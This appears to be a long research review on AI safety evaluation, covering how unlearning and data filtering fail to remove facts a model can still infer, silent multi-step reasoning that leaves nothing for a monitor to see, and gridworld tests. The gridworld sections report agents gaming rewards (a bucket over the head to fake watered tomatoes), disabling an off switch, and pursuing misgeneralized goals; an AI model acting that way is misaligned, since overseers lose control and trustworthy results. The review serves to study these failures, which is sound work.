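| Mistral 7B, before unlearning | 0.747 | 0.636 | 0.418 | 0.653 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.678 | 0.222 | 0.834 |
| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.008 | 0.270 | 0.002 | 0.717 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 0.000 | 0.438 | 0.001 | 0.839 |

Gradient ascent almost eliminated Mistral's direct answers but slightly improved its reversed ones, so the link between the two entities survived. Before unlearning, Mistral scored only 0.418 on multi-step questions, so its 0.222 after gradient ascent is about half its original score. *GONE* reports one minus each score, which makes Mistral appear to have "forgotten" 58% of the multi-step answers before any unlearning.

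The near-perfect results for NEDS call for some caution because the direct forgetting score in a separate robustness test on Llama is 0.062, compared with 1.000 in the main results. The scale may be reversed in that test, but the score for retained facts also differs, at 0.882 instead of 0.698.

In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated multi-step questions from the model's own knowledge instead of an outside database. Before unlearning, they asked Llama 3.1 8B about a person such as Stephen King, extracted facts from the replies, then asked about the people and things in those facts. To keep the search manageable, they explored 20% fewer of these entities at each new level. This produced about 140 entities per person after three levels and took between 228 and 1,942 calls to the model.

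They then asked one-step questions, such as who wrote *The Shining*, and multi-step questions, such as who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. Before unlearning, the model answered 98.6% of one-step questions correctly, 97.2% of two-step questions and 84.1% of three-step questions. After unlearning, these figures averaged 20.1%, 27.0% and 33.9% across 12 methods. Accuracy rose with the number of steps for every method, whereas before unlearning it had fallen. Referring to the intermediate entities by other names raised two-step accuracy by another 2.4 percentage points.

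A possible reason is that the model processes these questions in different layers. When the researchers decoded its internal activity, the answer to a one-step question usually appeared in the middle layers. For a two-step question, *The Shining* appeared in the first 11 layers and King in the later ones. Unlearning may therefore disrupt the route that direct questions use and leave another intact. The researchers propose this explanation but didn't test it by blocking either route.

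A correct answer to a multi-step question doesn't show that retained facts imply the forgotten one. The fact that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining* doesn't reveal who wrote it, so a model that names King must still have the forgotten link or another clue to it. In *GONE*, a model might correctly infer the director's country from where the film was made. A supporting path runs in the opposite direction, from facts the model keeps to the fact it should have lost. Multi-step questions are good at finding hidden knowledge, but a model could fail all of them and still state every fact needed to deduce the target.

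Using the model's own answers reduces the problem of missing facts but doesn't remove it. The generated questions covered about 78% of those in RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, and 66% of those in *TOFU*. Shah, Huang and colleagues expect the method to work less well for specialised knowledge, such as hazardous biology, because models answer general questions about such subjects less consistently.

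### An exact answer for uncertain beliefs

Deep unlearning is a yes-or-no standard, but when facts are uncertain, a tester also needs to know how confident the model should be after a change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) studied model editing, which replaces a fact in a trained model instead of removing it. They built a noisy world where they could calculate the correct confidence exactly.

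The researchers' test world has about 100,000 true facts based on Wikidata. The training text states each fact several times, sometimes wrongly, but the correct version is always the most common. Some facts make others more likely, so where a person studied, for example, affects their probable occupation. The researchers trained a small model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this text.

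They compared its beliefs with a Bayesian calculation, which starts by counting how often the text makes each claim. An edit counts as a large amount of new evidence, often equivalent to 1,000 extra sentences. The calculation for occupations is

P(occupation) = Σ P(school) × P(occupation | school)

where the sum covers every school the person might have attended. Suppose there are two schools, and 60% of people from the first become architects, compared with 10% from the second. If an edit raises the probability that Camila attended the first school from 0.10 to 0.95, the probability that she is an architect should rise from 0.15 to 0.575.

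The edits themselves always succeeded and hardly affected facts about other people. But when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a linked question, such as the person's occupation, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. It had answered 97% of the linked questions correctly before the edits, so it probably kept its old answers.

The 1% figure depends on an unusual feature of this world. The formula predicts someone's occupation from their school and gives no separate weight to sentences about that person's own occupation. In one example, the edit changed where a writer named Grace Stone Coates had studied, so under the invented world's rules the model should have concluded that she was probably a politician instead of a Hollywood producer. But a person who had often read that she was a producer would have little reason to change their mind, and a model that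 kept its answer would not be obviously irrational.

The model also reasoned poorly before any editing. For example, its probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't add up to 1. Hase and colleagues tested only this model and one editing method, and suggest that a larger model might do better. They didn't repeat the experiment with clean training text, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from noise.

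The comparison with an exact answer would still be useful for unlearning. If the remaining evidence makes a forgotten fact 73% likely, a model retrained without that fact might reasonably still assign it a high probability, so a method meant to match retraining shouldn't push confidence in the fact to zero.

### Damage outside the retain set

An incomplete retain set causes the opposite problem, since a tester can't notice the loss of knowledge that nobody thought to check. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in models that had unlearned harmful material. They took keywords from that material and wrote harmless questions about them. They removed any questions that the forgotten text could answer, then had another language model rate the unlearned models' replies from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant the reply was incomplete or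 gibberish.

The original models never scored 1 on these questions. After unlearning, the share of replies scoring 1 was 31.7% for NPO with retained facts, 38.5% for LLMU (a variant of gradient difference that also trains on mismatched answers), 45.7% for RMU and 75.2% for gradient ascent with a KL penalty. In some cases, the problem barely showed up on standard benchmarks. RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

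The paper reports that 98.7% of RMU's replies scored 1 on another set of questions. The researchers had trained a question generator to find prompts that made the unlearned model fail, and had kept only those that produced the worst replies. The final set for RMU had just 75 questions. The 98.7% figure shows that a search can find such failures, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

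Choosing retained facts far from the target can also hide damage. In *GONE*, the answer to a retained question must be more than three links from the target's answer, and the researchers check that no short path connects them. This avoids penalising a method for removing facts that support the target, although Wikidata could be missing a link that connects them. But damage is probably lightest among facts this far away. Shah, Huang and colleagues found that unlearning reduced average accuracy from over 98% to 61.7% for facts one step from the forgotten ones, and to 67.7% for facts two steps away.

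NEDS appears to preserve knowledge much better on some retain sets than on others. On Llama, its score for the distant facts in *GONE* fell only slightly, from 0.728 to 0.698. On RWKU, which tests closer facts, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 57.7%, while NPO kept it at 86.7%. NEDS also made the model forget more of the RWKU targets than NPO did, and the two benchmarks use different training data, so the choice of retained facts probably explains only part of the difference.

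Adding newly discovered losses to the retain set doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ko and colleagues tried this for three rounds with LLMU, unlearning again and searching for new failures each time. The average rating on questions about the keywords rose from 3.5 to 6.1 in the first round, fell to 2.4 in the second and recovered to 4.7 in the third, while the searches kept finding questions on which the model averaged about 1.1. When they instead fine-tuned the unlearned model directly on the questions it had failed, its ratings on those questions improved, but harmful replies returned, rising from zero to 10% or 90% depending on the training method.

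## When does a model infer what it was never told?

A person can sometimes deduce a deleted fact from a model's other answers, and the model may also be able to deduce it from the facts that remain. If so, developers gain little by leaving dangerous facts out of the training text or deleting them from the model after training.

A model can combine facts in writing, by setting out intermediate steps before it answers (a "chain of thought"), or silently, by answering at once. Models are much better at doing this in writing. But most experiments test silent inference, which is harder to monitor because the model writes nothing to show that it has combined the facts.

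### A world with one rule

Wang and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on an invented world. Its facts form a random graph with 200 relations and 20 facts for each entity, so a world of 2,000 entities has 40,000 basic facts. The only rule chains two of them:

(h, r₁, b) ∧ (b, r₂, t) → (h, r₁, r₂, t)

If the husband of Camila (h) is Xavier (b), and the child of Xavier is Wyatt (t), then the child of Camila's husband is Wyatt. A two-step question never names Xavier, the bridge entity.

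The researchers randomly split the basic facts into groups of 95% and 5%. The training data stated every basic fact, along with some of the two-step facts that follow from the larger group. It stated no two-step facts from the smaller group, so the model saw the basic facts in that group only on their own.

When the inferred-to-atomic ratio was 7.2, the model learned over 99% of its training data in about 14,000 training steps. At that point, it answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the larger group correctly. After about 50 times as many training steps, it answered almost all of them correctly. Researchers call this delay between memorising and generalising "grokking". On the smaller group, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million training steps.

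A higher ratio shortened the delay between memorising and generalising. At a ratio of 18, the model answered 96.7% of the new questions about the larger group before it had finished memorising the training data. Since raising the ratio also adds data, Wang and colleagues then fixed the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities. The larger worlds had more data, but the delay hardly changed.

Raising the ratio in these experiments changed only the share of conclusions stated in the training data. The facts and the rule stayed the same, and so did the logical density. Each basic fact in the larger group leads to about 19 conclusions within that group, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of them and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. At the highest ratio, the model learned to infer quickly, but few conclusions were left to infer. Density still matters because it limits how high the ratio can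 go.

### Why the ratio might matter

Wang and colleagues explain the result by counting how many facts a model must store. If there are A basic facts and the ratio of derived to basic facts is r, a model that memorises everything stores A(1 + r) facts.

The general solution is to look up the bridge entity, then use it to look up the answer. A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, each with its own weights. The model finds the bridge in its lower layers, so the facts it needs for the second step must also be stored in its upper layers. It therefore stores at most two copies of each basic fact, or 2A in total.

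| Ratio r | Memorising stores | General solution stores at most | Memorising stores at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5A | 1.5A | 1.0 times as much |
| 3.6 | 4.6A | 2A | 2.3 times as much |
| 18 | 19A | 2A | 9.5 times as much |

The limit is lower at a ratio of 0.5 because a model needs second copies only of facts that serve as second steps, and at most 0.5A facts do. The general solution may save nothing at that ratio.

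Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours solutions that store less. A higher ratio means memorising takes more storage, so the switch should come sooner. Adding entities increases the storage needed for memorising and for inferring in proportion, which would explain why the size of the world made little difference. Stronger weight decay also brought the switch forward, as this account predicts.

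The account also explains the failure on the smaller group. Those facts never served as second steps in training, so training did not push the model to store them in its upper layers. When Wang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share weights, the model did learn to combine those facts, though more slowly.

### Rebuilding facts that the text leaves out

Comparisons were easier than chains for models to learn. In another invented world, Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes each, such as age, and trained models to say which of two entities had the higher value. The models learned to compare entities correctly even when the facts involved had never appeared in a comparison. They could look up both values at the same time in the same layers, so they didn't need a second copy of the facts.

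In a harder version, which comes closest to the safety concern, the researchers left a tenth of the values, about 2,000 facts, out of the training data altogether. They kept about 108,000 comparisons between entities with omitted values and entities with stated ones, an average of 54 for each omitted fact. For example, if a text never gives Camila's age but says she is older than someone of 39 and younger than someone of 41, a reader can work out that she is 40.

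After long training, the model correctly answered 99.3% of questions comparing two entities whose values had been omitted, while guessing would get a third right. It could also state most of the omitted values when asked directly. So leaving the facts out didn't stop the model from learning them. But these facts had a great deal of support, and the researchers didn't reduce the number of comparisons to find out when the inference would fail.

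### Adding conclusions to sparse real data

Abramov and colleagues tried to raise the low ratio found in real data. They took small subsets of 2WikiMultiHopQA, used a language model to write more facts and questions, and then trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch. The accuracies in the table are for questions about facts that never appeared together during training.

| Type of question | Basic facts | Derived facts | Ratio | Accuracy |
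|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, original data | 120 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Comparison, enlarged data | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Chain of facts, original data | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Chain of facts, enlarged data | 800 | 5,000 | 6.25 | 0.07 |

The comparison questions were yes-or-no questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, so 0.59 is not far above guessing. For chains, the enlarged data raised accuracy to 0.93 on new combinations of facts that the training data had already combined in other ways. It barely helped with facts that had only appeared alone, as in the random graph.

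The enlarged data had both more facts and a higher ratio, and the researchers didn't test extra data at the original ratio. They found smaller gains when the facts came in full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short triples. They argue that even false synthetic facts can help by teaching the model how relations combine, but leave the effect on the model's factual accuracy to later work.

### A fact can work in one position and fail in another

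*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that the failure on uncombined facts is only partial. The study extended Wang and colleagues' design to test each position in the chain separately. The models first memorised the training data, then learned to answer new questions about facts they had seen combined. Much later, they also learned to answer questions in which an uncombined fact supplied the first step, but never those in which one supplied the second.

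To check this, the researchers chose some basic facts and removed every training example that used them as a second step. The model failed on questions that needed those facts as the second step, even when it had seen them used as the first. For example, a model might know that Xavier's child is Wyatt but be unable to use this after working out that Camila's husband is Xavier. Facts that appeared more often as second steps became usable sooner.

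Ye and colleagues also trained models on two-step facts alone, with no basic facts. These models still learned to answer new two-step questions, though it took longer. A model may therefore still be able to use a fact after a developer removes every sentence that states it directly, if the remaining text contains conclusions that depend on it.

Finding a bridge entity inside a model isn't good evidence that the model can reason with it. In the memorising stage, Ye and colleagues could read the correct bridge from the model's internal activity for 92% of the facts that appeared in combinations, but the model couldn't yet answer new two-step questions about those facts.

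The same limit appears in ordinary English. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a closest friend and other details. The training text included plain biographies of everyone, but it stated combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only one group. The researchers then trained the models to answer two-step questions about some people in this group and tested them on the rest.

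In the best of nine training formats, GPT-2 answered 76% of two-step questions about new people from the group with combined facts. Its accuracy never exceeded 2% for people who had only plain biographies, even though with some formats it recalled single facts about them at least 89% of the time. Sentences that named the friend didn't help on their own, but sentences that gave the birthday of "X's closest friend" without naming the friend raised accuracy to 54%.

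This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' result. The friends of people with plain biographies also had only plain biographies, so both steps relied on facts the model had not seen combined in training. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see facts combined in training before it can combine them without writing out the steps.

That conclusion may hold only for ordinary transformers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) trained recurrent-depth transformers, which run the same layers several times. Facts stored in those layers are available at every step, so the model doesn't need second copies. The training data came from a random graph with the same number of entities and relations as Wang and colleagues'. The ratio was again 7.2, and 5% of the facts never appeared in combinations.

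A model that ran four layers twice learned to combine these facts after about 7,000 passes through the data, and one that ran them four times needed about 2,000. A model that ran the four layers once never succeeded, and neither did one with eight separate layers. The looped models could also follow longer chains than any in training if they ran more loops, though too many loops made the answers worse. Leaving a fact out of a test world can therefore look safe with one kind of model, even though another kind could infer the missing fact from the same text.

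### Invented facts and real ones

Most of these models are small and were trained only on an invented world. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, instead started with models already trained on ordinary text, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and trained them further on invented facts. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models were then tested on where Russ's spouse was born.

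For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data included the two-step question and its answer, to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. All four models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on those 243 pairs.

Small changes to the design changed the result. Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also succeeded when only the first fact was invented. For example, it learned that a fictitious person's favourite programming language was Scala, then had to name the language's creator, which it already knew from ordinary text. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew about 65% of the real second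 facts, so it answered roughly 30% of the questions it could have answered.

Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and left the explanation to later work, but Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest one. The invented fact supplied the first step, and a model can use a fact there without having seen it combined with others. The real fact supplied the second step, and ordinary text about programming languages has probably used it that way many times. In the fully invented test, the model had never seen the second facts of the held-out pairs used that way. Putting the real fact first and the invented one second would test this explanation. The model should fail to combine them if the explanation is right.

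The ratio of derived to basic facts may also have contributed. Each pair with a worked example had one derived fact and two basic facts, a ratio of 0.5, and Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may not have been enough to teach silent inference.

More recent models do considerably better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions that join unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Few documents would contain the answer to such a question, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt also tried putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which lets a model do more computation without writing out any reasoning.

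| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with numbers added | Three steps | Three steps, with numbers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. All the models scored at or near chance on the four-step questions. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain, because users can't turn off its written reasoning. Greenblatt marked an answer wrong if the model returned any reasoning with it, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

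Training on a large amount of ordinary text doesn't guarantee this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. The models gave a person's birth year with almost perfect accuracy when one step was enough. When they had to identify another person first, only the largest transformers reached about 50% accuracy, and most models were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage. Silent inference may therefore be too weak to measure in the small models that researchers can afford to train from scratch.

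Tests that use purely synthetic facts probably understate how well current models can infer from well-known ones. The synthetic facts often appear in a single role and in separate documents, and the models tested are often small. Tests that use real facts can overstate this ability, since a model may have memorised the combined answer or seen both facts together. Greenblatt's questions reduce this risk, but they rely on famous facts, such as atomic numbers and Nobel Prize winners. A hazardous detail that appears in a few specialised papers may behave more like a synthetic fact.

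Failing at silent inference also does little to stop a model from reaching a conclusion if it can write out its reasoning. The models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment could usually combine the same invented facts in writing. Their silent failures suggest that a monitor might be able to see the inference in the written reasoning, but they don't show that the models were unable to make it.

### Hints scattered across many documents

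A missing fact may follow from thousands of weak hints instead of two clear statements. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact this way after a developer had removed every direct statement of it from the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, but no document identified City 50337 as Paris.

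The researchers hid five cities this way, with about 5,000 training examples for each. They added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that no single example revealed the answer. When asked to name a hidden city without writing out any reasoning, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food.

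When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, the model essentially failed to make the inference. A tester who checks for dangerous combinations by putting the relevant documents in a prompt could therefore miss what the model would learn by training on them, at least with a model like this one.

Models can also combine evidence when every piece is unreliable. In another test, the training data contained only the results of coin flips, and the model had to tell whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing the two with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often gave the wrong probability of heads, but those trained on the 80% coin assigned more probability to the answer 80% than those trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

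A model may also infer which documents to trust. In earlier experiments, models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when the training data also contained facts that confirmed the reliable sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the models infer a source's reliability from whether its claims fit the rest of the data. If so, adding false statements might not hide a dangerous fact well when other text supports the true version.

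These tests make inference easier than it would be in ordinary training data. The hints were numerous, had a uniform format and shared a label. The model already knew about Paris, so it only had to connect a new name to a familiar place. Rebuilding an unfamiliar laboratory method would be harder. Treutlein and colleagues judged that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, so that judgement may not hold for newer models.

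### Leaving a whole subject out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested omission on a realistic scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, after removing documents related to biological weapons. They measured what the models had learned using WMDP's biology questions, which cover knowledge related to such weapons but aren't dangerous themselves.

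The stronger of the two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. The weaker filter was the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed documents with listed terms to a classifier, which kept those that seemed harmless, so the weaker filter removed only 4.96%.

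Filtered models did no better than chance on questions answered without a list of options, but about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests outside biology. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Deeb and Roger had found that after unlearning, fine-tuning a model on some of the forgotten facts brought back most of the others. The filtered models, by contrast, resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

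The breadth of the filters may explain part of this success. They removed whole documents on a subject, and so probably removed many supporting facts along with the dangerous ones. This is more like deleting everything near the target than choosing a small cut through its supporting paths. A filter that removed only sentences stating particular facts would leave a model much more information from which to infer them.

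The filters couldn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, and filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, prevented this, but it failed when an attacker also fine-tuned the model. Each abstract contained the answer, so the questions tested whether a model could find information in a passage, not whether it could infer something the passage left out.

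The main experiments don't separately test inference from the remaining text. The ordinary WMDP questions provide some indirect evidence, because a model that had inferred the missing biology should have answered more of them correctly. But the results don't separate out the questions whose answers follow from the remaining documents. The models also had no training in following instructions and weren't asked to reason in writing. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%.

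A direct test would have the model reason in writing about omitted facts, some with supporting paths in the remaining text and some without. If the model did better on the supported facts, the difference would show how much it could infer from that text. The test would be worth running on models of several sizes, because models have become much better at combining facts, and a filter that protects a 6.9-billion-parameter model might do less for a stronger one.

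## What do gridworlds show about safety methods, and what do they leave out?

So far, logical density has described facts that a model might state. Gridworlds test what an agent does, so here the term must also cover the results of actions. The rules of a gridworld determine the outcome of each action, or at least how likely each outcome is. A tester who knows the layout can work out whether a move will trap a box or drop a robot in the water, so in this sense a gridworld is dense.

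Training levels can create links between facts that the rules don't require. If the cheese is in the top corner of every training maze, reaching the corner always means reaching the cheese. An agent that has learned to go to the corner then behaves just like one that has learned to go to the cheese, and the two behave differently only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

### A visible reward and a hidden score

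*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small environments for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour so that it earns more reward. Each grid is at most 10 cells by 10. The agent moves one cell at a time, loses a point for each step, and in several environments gains 50 points for reaching a goal cell.

Each environment has a reward, which the agent receives during training, and a performance score, which the agent never sees. The performance score measures what the designers wanted. In some environments the two are identical, and the difficulty is to keep earning reward when conditions change. In the others they differ, as they would if a designer had forgotten to include part of the goal in the reward.

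In one of these, a box stands between the agent and the goal. The agent can push the box but can't pull it. The direct route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, while a longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still push it back. The performance score deducts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. Suppose the direct route takes five steps and the longer one seven. The longer route gets 43 for both reward and performance. The direct route earns a reward of 45 but a performance score of only 35, so an agent that maximises its reward will take it and trap the box.

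Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Both learned to earn high rewards but got poor performance scores in the box environment and three others. For example, an agent was supposed to water tomatoes but put a bucket over its head, which made every tomato look watered. These failures were predictable, since neither algorithm had a way to pursue a goal that its reward left out. The environments are more useful for testing methods that are meant to pursue such goals.

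### A side-effect penalty in small grids

One such method is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested on five small grids, including a version of the box puzzle. It penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. The agent's adjusted reward for taking action a in situation s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

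Here R is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect under a different, auxiliary goal if it took the given action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The sums run over all auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner lowers their values to 9 and 5, a total change of 6. Dividing by 20 gives 0.3, and multiplying by the paper's usual λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.2. Reaching the goal is worth 1 in these tests, and two extra steps reduce that by less than 0.01. The longer route is therefore better, as long as its moves change the auxiliary values much less than the push does.

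The designer doesn't have to tell the agent that trapping boxes is bad. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals by assigning each state of the grid a random reward between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 goals, but five were enough. Their explanation is that a trapped box makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify.

The other four grids test whether the agent bumps into a person, disables its own off switch, puts a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt where it will break, or blocks a pallet moving towards someone.

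| Method | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with planning | none |
| AUP without planning | off switch |
| AUP, penalising only losses of ability | off switch |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | off switch, pallet |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | vase |
| Relative reachability, an earlier penalty | off switch, vase |
| No penalty | box, person, off switch |

Failures in a gridworld can be traced to a single term of the penalty formula, which would be hard in a world with thousands of objects. An agent that disables its off switch gains abilities, so a formula that penalizes only lost abilities doesn't discourage it. If the penalty compares the world with one where the agent never acted, a rescued vase counts as a lasting side effect, and the agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back.

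The version of AUP that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with an exact model of the grid, which few real agents would have. Turner and colleagues designed the off-switch test themselves, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it adopted AUP's other design choices.

### The same penalty where effects spread

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much richer test world and warned that penalties such as AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. It loses no reward for disturbing green cells, but a hidden score compares the final green cells with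 those that would have existed if the agent had done nothing.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the grids, so an agent couldn't learn to pursue goals that assigned a random reward to each state. They let an agent wander at random, trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. They also replaced exact planning with learned estimates and raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, so that the agent could learn its task before the penalty became strong.

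The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes a simpler penalty on any change from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward | Penalty on any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | higher than PPO's | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Create cells, with more green cells present | 63% | lower than PPO's | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
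| Create cells, while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | usually no reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar to PPO's | far fewer side effects but less reward than AUP |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, but it no longer prevented them. In the basic cell-creation task, AUP's side effects were 28% of PPO's. This rose to 39% in the task with yellow cells, which differs only in that the level changes by itself, and to 63% in the task with more green cells. AUP therefore seems to have coped better with a changing world than with a more crowded one, though the comparison isn't exact because the training schedules also differed.

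Movement in the world mattered much more for the simpler penalty. The penalty did well on side effects when nothing moved unless the agent disturbed it, because the agent then caused almost every change. When yellow cells appeared at random, it penalised the agent for changes the agent hadn't caused. A researcher who tested it only in still worlds could have concluded that it was the safer method.

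Some lessons from the small grids didn't carry over to SafeLife. In the grids, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects, and the box puzzle needed about five. In SafeLife, one goal worked well, but four or eight gave poor results, which surprised Turner and colleagues. The suitable penalty strength, λ, also changed. The grids used 0.67, but the SafeLife agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

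The SafeLife results also varied between runs. In separate runs on the basic task, AUP with the same settings caused just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. The main comparison trained agents on only eight levels at a time and tested them on the same levels. When the researchers used more levels, side effects tended to increase, although AUP still caused fewer than PPO.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running, to avoid choosing it by hand. It also allows any scoring function in place of AUP's estimates of future reward. The method gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to recognise those outcomes when they happen.

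### A coin that is always at the far end

Agents can also fail when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. CoinRun isn't a gridworld, but its training levels contained the kind of link described above, because the coin was always at the far right.

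After training on 100,000 levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Leike and colleagues had found a different failure when they moved a bridge over lava by one cell. Their agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall until time ran out, so they had lost the skill itself.

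Counting the coins an agent collects can overstate how often it seeks them. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent still picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent that ignored coins altogether would have run into the coin in 55.50% of levels, so most of the apparent successes were accidents.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going to it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Agents needed more variation in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese at random places near the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

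Breaking the link doesn't always identify a single goal, because several features may occur together. In one maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training levels favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the way the agents learned.

### Choosing levels that break the link

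A few training mazes with the cheese outside the corner may not be enough to teach an agent to look for cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average if it never finds the cheese elsewhere. If training stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce either an agent that looks for cheese or one that looks for corners.

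*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result and studies a remedy. Regret is the best score any agent could get on a level minus the score this agent gets. The method trains the agent to minimize its highest regret, while a second process searches for levels where its regret is high. An agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the second process should keep selecting those levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. The paper proves that an agent trained perfectly this way can't have the wrong goal on any mix of the available levels.

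They then tested three kinds of maze. In "cheese in the corner", ordinary training on randomly chosen levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels broke the link. The threshold was also about 10% for a maze with keys and chests, but only about 1% for a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish. Together with the 2% that worked in CoinRun, these figures suggest that no single percentage is safe. The regret-based methods all succeeded in "cheese in the corner" when 1% of levels broke the link, and some succeeded with fewer.

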